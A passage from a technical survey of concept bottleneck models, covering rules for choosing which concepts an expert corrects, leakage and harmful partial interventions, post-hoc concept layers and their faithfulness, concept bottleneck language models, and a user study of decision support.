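Checking concepts takes up an expert's time, so it matters which ones the expert checks first. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing. The simplest rule picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. It halved the error on the bird task after 12 corrections per photograph, while random choice needed 43. When they corrected whole groups of concepts, the rule needed 7 of the 28 groups and random choice needed 11.

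Another rule also considers how much the answer would change. For each concept, it computes the answer with the concept present and with it absent, and weights the two changes by the concept's probability. Shin and colleagues measured changes in the distribution over classes, but the rule is easy to adapt to the invented knee model by using the size of the change in severity:

| Concept | Score | Distance from 0.5 | Expected change in severity |
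|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Bone spur | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Sclerosis | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Under both rules, the doctor would check the bone spur first. In the original example, however, the mistake was in the narrowing score, which should have been 0.10, and the uncertainty rule would have the doctor check that score last. Rules of this kind depend on g being uncertain where it is wrong, so they can miss confident errors caused by its reliance on the clinic's marker.

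Shin and colleagues tested a rule that picks the concept with the largest error to correct. It did very well, but it needs the concepts' true values in advance, so it only shows how much other rules could improve.

The best practical rule for choosing which concepts to correct varied with the data and how the model was trained. For bird models trained sequentially or jointly, choosing the concepts expected to most reduce uncertainty about the answer did worse than choosing at random. Sharing a budget of corrections across a batch of photographs worked better than giving each photograph the same number, because it left more corrections for the difficult ones.

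No rule can make up for missing concepts. In synthetic data with half of the relevant concepts hidden, the error stayed around 13% even after all available corrections. On SkinCon, a set of expert-labelled skin-disease images, corrections made sequential and joint models less accurate whichever rule the researchers used.

### When the right value makes the answer worse

Leakage is one explanation for such results. For example, the model described earlier always gives "black wings" a score of 0.90 for species A and 0.99 for species B. Its f can classify every bird correctly by checking whether the score is above 0.95. If a user confirms that each bird's wings are black, every score becomes 1 and f classifies every bird as species B. When the two species are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every correction was true.

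The correction was harmful here because it removed the information that separated the species and replaced it with a value that f had learned to associate with species B.

*Measuring What Matters* tests for this with generated pictures of two types of robot, where a known rule assigns the type from body features such as the shape of the head or feet. The study compared several concept sets and three sources of corrections: the dataset's own labels, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept, and a language model given the picture. An ordinary network without concepts was right 88% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of standard concept bottleneck models, with a label-free version in the last two rows.

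| Concept set | No corrections | Dataset labels | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Concepts people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Concepts a language model wrote | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |

Correcting the predicted concepts with the labels raised the model's accuracy above the ordinary network's when the model used the right concepts, but greatly reduced it when the concepts were automated. To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts a model predicts are present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had therefore relied on details of the scores that rounding removes, which is good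 evidence of leakage.

A corrector's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to how much its corrections help. On the first two concept sets, the language model and the simulated expert were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

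A sensible-looking rule for f can have the same effect. When the researchers forbade a negative weight on knees, the weight became zero, and accuracy before corrections rose because g could not detect knees. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the restriction.

### Corrections on unfamiliar data

Koh and colleagues also tested their bird models on shifted data, but without correcting the predicted concepts. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The concept bottleneck models had an error of 48–50%, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. This suggests that concepts can make a model more robust to changes in background, but the test didn't measure whether corrections still work after such a change.

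The robot experiment gives more direct evidence. The training data contained only six of the ten foot types, and the list of concepts that people would draw up from this data named those six. In the test data, 40% of the robots had one of the other four types. After every possible correction to its predicted concepts, the standard model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest. When the foot concept was instead whether the feet were pointed or flat, the figures were 91% and 93%.

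This failure can happen without leakage. A robot with a new foot type has none of the six named types, so a person correcting the concepts has no way to indicate that the robot's feet are pointed.

Extra information in the concept representation didn't solve the problem either. Concept embedding models encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, since a probe trained on those robots could recover it 99% of the time. Probes trained on familiar robots recovered it only 30–90% of the time. An f trained only on familiar feet would have the same difficulty.

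Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can severely weaken corrections when the data shift, citing *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, which he co-wrote. He also takes seriously the worry that leakage encourages shortcuts, but he doesn't try to answer that worry because he regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks.

### The case for benign leakage

His defence starts from incomplete concept sets. When the concepts don't determine the answer, an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere, so he argues that designers should control this leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation Ĉ_i has two parts: C̄_i, which a correction overwrites, and a remainder R_i, which it leaves unchanged. R is all the remainders together.

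- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold everything in the image that bears on the answer and that the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C₋ᵢ), where "−i" means all concepts except i. The part that a correction overwrites carries as much information about the answer as the true concept would.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the joint training loss:

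L_Y + λ L_C + λ_int L_int

L_int is the error in the answer after every named concept is replaced with its true value. The best possible f has expected loss H(Y | C, R), which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training can't change H(Y | C), which depends only on the data, so lowering this loss means raising I(Y; R | C), which is sufficiency. The proof assumes that corrections overwrite only the concept part and that f is flexible enough to make the best use of its input.

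No comparable loss guarantees localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation tends to follow anyway, because training favours simple solutions. When f receives the true concept in a known place, it is simpler for f to read it there than for g to encode the same information again elsewhere.

Earlier models use versions of this idea. During training, concept embedding models correct each concept with 25% probability, and probabilistic ones with 50% probability. Independent training is the extreme case, because f is trained only on true concept values.

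He tested the loss on bird images, using 22 of the 112 concepts. Large hybrids, joint models with logits, and concept embedding models trained without random corrections had gained little or nothing from corrections. With the new loss, all of them improved when corrected. The hybrid with 500 unnamed units reached 73.3% accuracy without corrections, compared with 47.6% for an independent model. Its largest weights resembled the independent model's, and the two ranked images by their concepts almost equally well, scoring 93.7% and 93.9% on a measure where 50% is chance. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts corrected.

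This shows that leakage does not always ruin corrections. It also gives a practical reason to accept some leakage, since a hospital would be unlikely to choose the model that is right 48% of the time.

The argument about interpretability is less convincing. Espinosa Zarlenga says that when concepts are incomplete, they can't fully explain a model's predictions, even if the model has no leakage. But such a model's answer depends entirely on its concept values, so the concepts do explain that answer, even if they can't fully explain the correct one. In the hybrid, they don't fully explain the model's answer either, because 500 unnamed units also contribute to it. He calls most objections about interpretability unfalsifiable because they don't define the term, but researchers can test whether a user can work out the model's answer from the displayed scores.

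### Harm on the way to full correction

L_int trains the model for the case in which every concept has its true value. In practice, a doctor might correct only two scores. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) examines what happens when someone corrects only some of the concepts.

They first prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, and sufficiency as closely as one likes, and still get much worse when corrected. Their construction has one named concept C and one hidden factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is C + bU. The side channel stores Z, which is 1 when the predicted concept and U differ and 0 when they match. To recover U, f compares Z with the concept value it receives. Take b = 3 and an input where C and U are both 1, but g wrongly predicts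 0 for the concept:

| | Concept value f receives | Z | U as f recovers it | Model's answer | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Correcting the concept replaces an error of 1 with an error of 3, because Z was only suited to the wrong prediction. If g is wrong 5% of the time, the mean squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.45. At this error rate, sufficiency falls short by 0.29 bits out of 1, which is a large gap. The gap shrinks as g makes fewer mistakes, but a larger b can keep the harm high.

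The theorem is less damaging to the original defence than it may seem. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on f. In this example, training with L_int would also push the model to store U itself in the side channel, which would solve the problem.

The experiments are a stronger challenge, because they include models trained with L_int. Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, labeled each image for them, and trained three hybrids on each set. One hybrid had no special loss, one had L_int, and one had L_int plus a new penalty. The penalty applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss, and training samples such steps at random. They then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders, the same for all three models. They counted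 an order as harmful if the average test loss rose above its level with no corrections at any point before the last correction.

| Training | Change in loss after all 50 corrections | Largest rise along the way | Harmful orders | Accuracy without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special loss | +0.0198 | – | – | 77.9% |
| L_int | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| L_int and new penalty | – | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

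With L_int, correcting every concept was safe on average, but 91.2% of the correction orders passed through a state worse than no correction. The new penalty removed most of the harm with almost no loss of accuracy. Harm was greater when the concept set left more of the species unexplained.

The size of the harm matters as much as its frequency. The researchers counted any rise above 0.00000001 as harmful. A rise of 0.0054 is like lowering the probability of the correct species from 0.700 to 0.696, which few users would notice. An average can hide larger harm to individual photographs, and the study doesn't report how many answers changed from right to wrong.

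Correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by only 0.0019 with L_int, so the hybrids trained with L_int barely benefited from having their named concepts corrected. They used noisier labels and a lower weight on L_int than the 22-concept hybrid, and either could be the reason.

### What corrections reveal about the concept predictor

In a plain concept bottleneck model, correcting every concept replaces f(g(x)) with f(c), which uses neither the image nor g. A g that produced random numbers would give the same fully corrected accuracy. This accuracy is therefore evidence only about f, and doesn't show that the whole model is interpretable.

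The result of correcting only some concepts depends on the scores g gave the others, but it doesn't show what g based those scores on. In the invented knee model, correcting the narrowing score lowers the severity by the same amount whether g measured the joint or read the clinic's marker.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, made ordinary networks correctable too. They started with networks trained only on answers and used a small set of examples with concept labels:

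1. They train a probe q to predict the concepts from the network's activations z at one layer.
2. When a user supplies concept values c′, they search for new activations z′ that agree with c′ according to the probe but stay close to z. The search minimises λ L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′), where d is the distance between the two sets of activations.
3. The rest of the network computes a new answer from z′.

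They define intervenability as the average loss before corrections minus the average loss after them. They then fine-tune the network to give better answers from the edited activations. In the version they tested, fine-tuning changes only the layers after z.

On pictures of animals, corrections helped even before fine-tuning. On chest x-rays, where the task was to detect any abnormal finding, corrections helped only after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network outperformed a concept bottleneck model on this task, both with and without corrections.

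Fine-tuning left the earlier layers unchanged, so it couldn't have changed what the network detected in an x-ray or which pixels it used. But the same activations, which had been useless for corrections, became useful for them. Intervenability can therefore change without any change in how the network detects concepts.

In a similar experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took a network with no loss for predicting concepts, assigned 22 of its units to the 22 bird concepts, and trained it with L_int. The network became correctable, and its units tracked their concepts moderately well, with an average ranking score of 80.8%, where 50% is chance. Training with L_int gave the network the true concept values, so it did learn from concept labels. But it learned to use those values, and nothing directly trained it to detect the concepts.

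Corrections are still useful to a doctor who can see on the x-ray that the joint space is normal. The doctor can make the model's answer reflect that fact without knowing why g got it wrong. But the correction doesn't change g, so if the clinic's marker raised this patient's score, it can raise the next patient's too.

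## Concept layers added to models that are already trained

Training a concept bottleneck model from scratch requires images labelled with concepts. Few organisations have these for their own task, but many have an ordinary trained network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) showed in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* how to add a concept layer to such a network without retraining it. Researchers usually call the result a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, but it is a new model rather than a post-hoc explanation of the old one.

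### From activations to named scores

The method has four steps:

1. Freeze the network and remove its final classifier. The rest of the network turns an image into a list of activations, a.
2. For each concept, collect images that show it and images that don't (the researchers used 50 of each). Fit a linear boundary between the two groups' activations, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept's vector, v.
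3. Score a new image on each concept by how far its activations extend in that direction: (a · v) / (v · v).
4. Train a sparse linear classifier to predict the answer from the scores. A penalty pushes most of its weights to zero.

Suppose a network has two activations and the vector for "stripes" is (1, 1). An image with activations (3, 1) gets a stripes score of 4/2 = 2, and one with activations (1, −1) gets a score of 0.

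The frozen network and the concept vectors together act as the concept predictor g, and the new classifier is the label predictor f. Only step 2 needs concept labels, and its images can come from another dataset. On the CUB bird dataset, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed about 20 times as many concept labels to match the retrofitted model's accuracy.

Koh and colleagues pointed out that finding a concept's direction in a network doesn't let a user correct the concept, because nobody knows how to change the activations so that only that concept changes. Adding a concept layer to the trained network avoids this problem because the network's answer then depends on the concept scores, which a user can overwrite.

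### Where the concepts come from

The simplest source of concepts is a separate labelled dataset. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight skin-lesion concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from one collection of images and used them in a cancer classifier trained on another. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists a simpler way to get a concept vector from labelled images, which is to subtract the average activations for images without the concept from the average for images with it.

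An image-and-text network such as CLIP can replace the labelled images. CLIP places pictures and phrases in the same space, so its encoding of the word "stripes" can serve as the concept vector. This works directly only if the frozen network is CLIP. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) extends the idea to other networks. CLIP scores every training image against every concept's name, and training finds a direction for each concept in the other network's activations that reproduces CLIP's pattern of scores. The method drops any concept whose direction produces a pattern with a similarity to CLIP's below 0.45 on validation images.

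Yuksekgonul's retrofit reached 52.0% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with labelled concepts and 60.0% with CLIP concepts. Some of the improvement may have come from the number of concepts, since the CLIP list had 527 and the labelled list had 170. The researchers also warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as the blue-whitish veil.

A third approach discovers features first and names them afterwards. It typically uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this approach is not guaranteed to find the concepts a user wants. For example, a radiologist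 who needs the concept "sclerosis" might not get a feature for it.

### Explaining a different model

A person can follow f in a retrofitted model, but the frozen network still produces the concept scores. If the spur score is high, the retrofit shows which direction in the activations raised it, but the activations have no names.

The retrofit can also give different answers from the original. On CIFAR-100, a classifier that used the activations directly was right 70.1% of the time, while the retrofit with labelled concepts was right 52.0% of the time. This gap means the two disagreed on at least 18% of the images. If a hospital kept its original network and used a retrofit to explain it, the retrofit would sometimes explain an answer the original network didn't give.

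Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a remedy for the lost accuracy, called a residual connection. They train f, freeze it, and then train a second linear classifier r on the activations to make up for f's errors:

class scores = f(concept scores) + r(a)

| Task | Original | Retrofit | Retrofit with residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Birds, accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
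| Skin cancer, ranking score (0.5 is chance) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |

The residual is a side channel. The researchers report that it mostly changed answers where f's confidence was low, and that the changes corrected mistakes. In those cases, though, the concepts pointed to a different answer from the model's final one. This must have happened for at least 16% of the CIFAR-100 images, because accuracy was 68.0% with the residual and 52.0% without it.

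A residual can also make the model harder to repair. In one test, every training photograph of a table contained a dog, but none of the test photographs of tables did. The researchers set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the other weights. Over ten such cases, the edit raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points without a residual and 5.8 points with one, probably because the residual still carried information about the removed concept. In a similar experiment where volunteers chose which concepts to remove, the gains were almost equal (9.9 and 9.4 points), so the size of this effect is uncertain.

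### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) added concept layers with meaningless concepts to trained models. They drew each concept vector's coefficients at random, scaled the vector to length 1, and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of a classifier with no concept layer. Layers with real concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than layers with the same number of random ones. Results were similar on three other datasets, including the CUB bird dataset.

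The researchers explain this by showing how a classifier can undo the random projection. Their exact version of the argument makes three assumptions:

- The activations vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is fixed.
- The original classifier is linear, with weights W, up to the final conversion into probabilities.
- There are at least m random concepts, with coefficients P, and any function σ applied to their scores is reversible.

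The concept scores are then c = σ(PUz). A classifier can reverse σ, solve for z, rebuild the activations and apply the original weights:

class scores = W U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

where (PU)⁺ is the matrix that solves for z. If the concept layer applies no σ, this whole expression is linear in c, so it is a solution that the usual linear f could learn.

For example, take a network with three activations in which the third is always the sum of the first two. They vary in only two directions, so two random concepts are enough. Let the concepts be

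c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ and c₂ = −a₁ + 2a₃

and let the original score for "cardinal" be a₁ − a₂ + 2a₃. An image with activations (2, 1, 3) has concept scores of 7 and 4 and a cardinal score of 7. Solving the equations gives a₁ = 2c₁ − 3c₂ and a₂ = −c₁ + 2c₂, and substituting these into the original classifier gives

cardinal score = 5c₁ − 7c₂ = 35 − 28 = 7

The result is the same for every image this network can produce. If someone had named the two concepts "red belly" and "long bill", the explanation would be "red belly +35, long bill −28". The arithmetic would be correct, but it would be equally correct with any other names.

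Activations in real networks probably lie near a low-dimensional surface that is curved rather than flat. For that case, the researchers use a theorem showing that random projections approximately preserve distances. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the number of activations. Recovering the activations may then require a nonlinear classifier, and a sparsity penalty can rule out the exact solution even when the surface is flat. The experiments are therefore important because they show that random concepts still worked with a sparse linear classifier.

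This result shows that task accuracy can't be used to distinguish meaningful concepts from meaningless ones, since both can give high accuracy. The concepts in real retrofits may still be meaningful.

### Testing the concept layer directly

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the images the model will be used for. They measured faithfulness on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They trained a network on images with several objects, then froze it and added concept layers for a new task, classifying single objects into 36 classes.

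Each concept layer was tested with two classifiers. One was trained on the layer's scores, as f normally is. The other applied the correct rule, which maps each combination of shape, colour and texture to its class. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the correct rule should predict the right classes.

| Source of concept labels | Match with the layer's own training labels | True concept accuracy on the task | Answers, learned classifier | Answers, correct rule |
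|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, unrelated patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
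| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was at least 99% accurate in every row, while the correct rule's accuracy ranged from 100% to barely above the roughly 3% expected from guessing. A developer who looked only at the usual accuracy figure would see no difference between the first row and the last.

Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are probably absent from any one object, so a layer that usually predicts "absent" can be right 85% of the time and still be useless as input to the correct rule. Grounding DINO learned from natural images, so its result for geometric shapes on a white background may be weak evidence of how well it performs on photographs.

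The researchers also compared the direction of each learned concept vector with the direction learned from true labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.96 for task images and 0.47 for unrelated patterns. It was only 0.02 for the layer trained with random errors, even though that layer got 98% of the concepts right, so this measure is a poor guide to accuracy for layers trained on imperfect labels.

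### When the concept images come from elsewhere

The unrelated patterns show what can go wrong with a separate dataset. "Striped" has the same meaning for a sheet of stripes and for a small striped square, but the two can produce different activations, so a boundary that works for one may fail for the other. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known theorem to limit the damage:

concept error on the task ≤ concept error on the source + d/2 + smaller terms

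Here d measures how different the two sets of images are. The researchers estimate it by training a simple classifier on the images' activations to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier's error rate is ε, d is about 2(1 − 2ε).

A classifier that can only guess has ε = 0.5, so d is 0. One that is wrong 5% of the time gives d = 1.8 and adds 0.9 to the limit. Since the average error can't exceed 1 when concepts are scored from 0 to 1, a limit that high rules out very little. The estimate is more useful for ranking datasets. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 among four sets of Elements images, and above 0.85 in a test with the CUB birds and Broden, a general collection of labelled images.

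A hospital could use this check without labelling any of its own x-rays. If a simple classifier easily separates its x-rays from those that supplied the "bone spur" examples, the spur scores need checking. A large d doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because the x-rays might differ only in something harmless, such as their borders.

### Mistakes in machine-made labels

Labels from an image-and-text network avoid this mismatch because they describe the task's own images. They contain mistakes, but the table shows that the number of mistakes doesn't by itself determine how well the layer works. The layer trained with 25% random errors was almost perfect. Even with those errors, images that show a concept have an average label of 0.75 and images that don't have an average of 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them.

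Systematic mistakes don't average out in this way. If a network labels every picture of water "boat", the concept layer learns to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that a linear concept layer trained on machine-made labels is also the best one for the true labels when

average of (machine label − true label) × activation = 0

for every concept and every activation. Errors that tend to occur when a particular activation is high break this condition. CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all made such errors, both on Elements and for the first 50 concepts of the CUB birds.

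The researchers propose ranking labelling networks by the average correlation between their errors and the activations. The correlations were 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranks best. But the differences are tiny, and Grounding DINO did far worse than the other two with the correct rule. The measure can detect systematic errors, but this ranking is weak evidence about which network to use. Calculating the correlations also requires some true concept labels, which people who use these methods often lack.

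### Retrofits from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods make retrofits faster to train or more flexible. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) starts with a finished concept bottleneck model and adds only a module that predicts which concepts rise and fall together. A user's correction to one concept can then update the others, as in the stochastic models described earlier. On the CUB bird dataset, the module raised species accuracy from 67.4% to 68.4% and made corrections more effective. Training it took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a stochastic model trained from scratch. Users can switch the module off to restore the original answers, which could matter if a regulator has approved the original model. The study used only one dataset, and the module leaves the existing concept predictor unchanged, including any shortcuts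 it relies on.

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) presents a method for converting frozen image classifiers into concept bottleneck models without CLIP or concept labels. The paper tests the method on more than 40 classifiers and reports higher accuracy than CLIP-based models trained with labels. Given the random-concept result, that accuracy can't count as evidence that the concepts are right.

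*Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a network's own activations and uses multimodal language models to describe and score them. It then approximates each image's activations with a few of the selected concepts.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, argue that concepts chosen in advance may be too weak for the task or impossible to learn from the data. Their method works as follows:

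1. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the trained network's activations.
2. For each feature, GPT-4.1 sees ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and proposes a name. The instructions forbid class names.
3. GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 images for each concept, marking whether the named concept is present.
4. The researchers train a new concept layer on these labels and a sparse classifier on its scores.

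They regard a feature's name as only a hypothesis about what the feature responds to, so they did not use the autoencoder's features directly. The extra labelling makes the scores follow the name. However, the layer may no longer match the feature the original network had learned, and any systematic mistakes by GPT-4.1 can enter the scores.

Engineers Ireland, a professional body, reports that the method allows only five concepts per prediction. This limit shortens explanations and makes it harder for a classifier to rebuild the activations by combining many scores. The method was the most accurate of the concept bottleneck models compared on tasks such as identifying birds and skin lesions, but De Santis said black-box models still outperform it.

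### Choosing fewer concepts with AnyBottle

An autoencoder can produce thousands of features, far too many for a person to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, choose a small set by comparing a concept model with an opaque classifier, the "teacher", trained on the same frozen network. Each round adds one concept:

1. Find the images on which the current concepts reproduce the teacher's output worst.
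2. In those images, find the patches that influence the teacher but not the concept model.
3. Shortlist the features that are active in those patches.
4. Add the feature that best accounts for the remaining difference from the teacher, and retrain the concept model.

In one round on Imagenette, an easy set of ten classes, this added a feature for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws.

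| Dataset | Concepts selected | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Ten dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| Twenty animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| Fifteen machines | 110 | +0.3 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 |
| Seven skin conditions | 447 | −2.2 |

On average, models with randomly chosen features used 231 concepts and scored 2.1 points below the teacher, compared with 145 concepts and 0.4 points without random selection. During the final training, the researchers cut the concept list short at random points so that the model would learn to answer from any number of concepts. The model needed two concepts to exceed 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

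Stammer and colleagues say that their method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, not for correctness, so if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the concept model can reproduce it. They warn that a small set of sensible-looking concepts does not show that the teacher has no shortcuts. They also recommend checking the automatically generated names before using the model for important decisions.

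They expect shortcuts to be easier to spot in a list of a few dozen concepts, which is plausible. In the invented knee example, a feature called "letter in the corner" would be hard to miss among 40 concepts, but a feature that responded to image compression might be named "joint edge" and go unnoticed. The study doesn't test whether reviewers find such faults. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the concept model and the teacher agree on individual images.

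### Concept layers in language models

AnyBottle also works on text. On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, it matched the teacher's accuracy of roughly 90% using about 94 concepts. But *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that few concept bottleneck models handle text.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built one of the larger systems. To classify texts, they first asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and got 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. A separate network turned each concept and each text into a vector, and the product of the two vectors was the concept's score for that text. After correcting these scores, the researchers trained a language model's concept layer to reproduce them and put a sparse linear classifier on top.

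The correction sets a concept's score to zero if the score is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. Suppose a negative review complains about the price but praises the lobster, and its initial scores are 0.4 for "overpriced" and 0.5 for "amazing flavors". Because ChatGPT listed "amazing flavors" under positive reviews, the correction changes that concept's score to 0.

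| Dataset | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Sun and colleagues say the step fixes inaccurate scores. It does remove some, but in the lobster review it replaces a correct score with a wrong one. It also makes every concept label depend on the answer, much as the class-level bird labels do, so the higher accuracy is not evidence of better concept detection.

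Crowdworkers gave better evidence by rating how well each concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a version of two earlier methods. This supports the names for texts with high concept scores but doesn't test them for texts with moderate scores. In another experiment, the researchers removed "overpriced" from the Yelp model, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model found the idea of overpricing in 79% of these reviews. In the other 21%, either that model missed the idea or the "overpriced" unit had responded to something else.

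Writing text is harder, because no list of concepts contains everything that determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore use a hybrid design that adds unnamed units alongside the concept units. For AG News, the only named concepts were the four categories: world, sport, business and technology. The unnamed units have to represent nearly everything else, including grammar and the details of the story.

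The unnamed units could also carry the category, which would leave the named units with no influence. To prevent this, the researchers train a linear classifier to detect the concepts from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier's output uninformative. They then test whether the named units control the generated text by setting one to 100 and the others to 0, and checking whether the text belongs to the chosen category.

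| Dataset | Text in the chosen category, without this training | With this training |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp | 69% | 95% |
| AG News | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia | 21% | 76% |

The training clearly makes the named units more effective. It may leave some information about the concepts in the unnamed units, since it targets only what a linear classifier can detect. Fluency also varied between datasets. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. The concept model's perplexity was worse than an ordinary model's on Yelp (13.0 against 6.6) and slightly better on DBpedia (37.6 against 41.5).

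Researchers have since varied what the concepts control and where they sit in the model. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses a concept layer to control properties of a whole protein while the model generates it piece by piece. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept bottlenecks at different layers of a text classifier, whereas many earlier designs have a single concept stage near the output.

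Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and two steer the reply towards harmless or toxic text. The chatbot classified requests correctly 99.96% of the time, and its replies followed the steering 91% of the time. A user can see that the chatbot flagged a request as harmful and which words raised the score. But the user can't tell from these four units why the reply contains a particular fact or piece of advice, because the choice of words also depends on the unnamed units.

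## User studies of decisions made with concept explanations

In the correction experiments, a program usually had the right value for every concept. A person has to notice a mistake first, and may overlook it, change a value that was already right, or ignore the model's new answer. An explanation can also make a wrong answer look well founded. Measuring these effects requires a study with people, and the most useful comparison is between those who see the concepts and those who see only the model's answer.

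### Fraudulent emails and two sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 705 people recruited online. In one experiment, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items without feedback.

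Each task had its own concept bottleneck model with six concepts, three pointing to each class. The email concepts included time pressure and a request to reply, and the bird concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. The researchers picked the items so that the model was right on eight of each person's ten and wrong on two. Participants had one of four levels of support:

| What participants saw | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
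|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could edit | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did better than people without support on both tasks, and slightly better than the model's 80%. But they did not significantly outperform people who saw only the answer, even on the bird task, where the concept groups did better than the unsupported group and the answer-only group did not.

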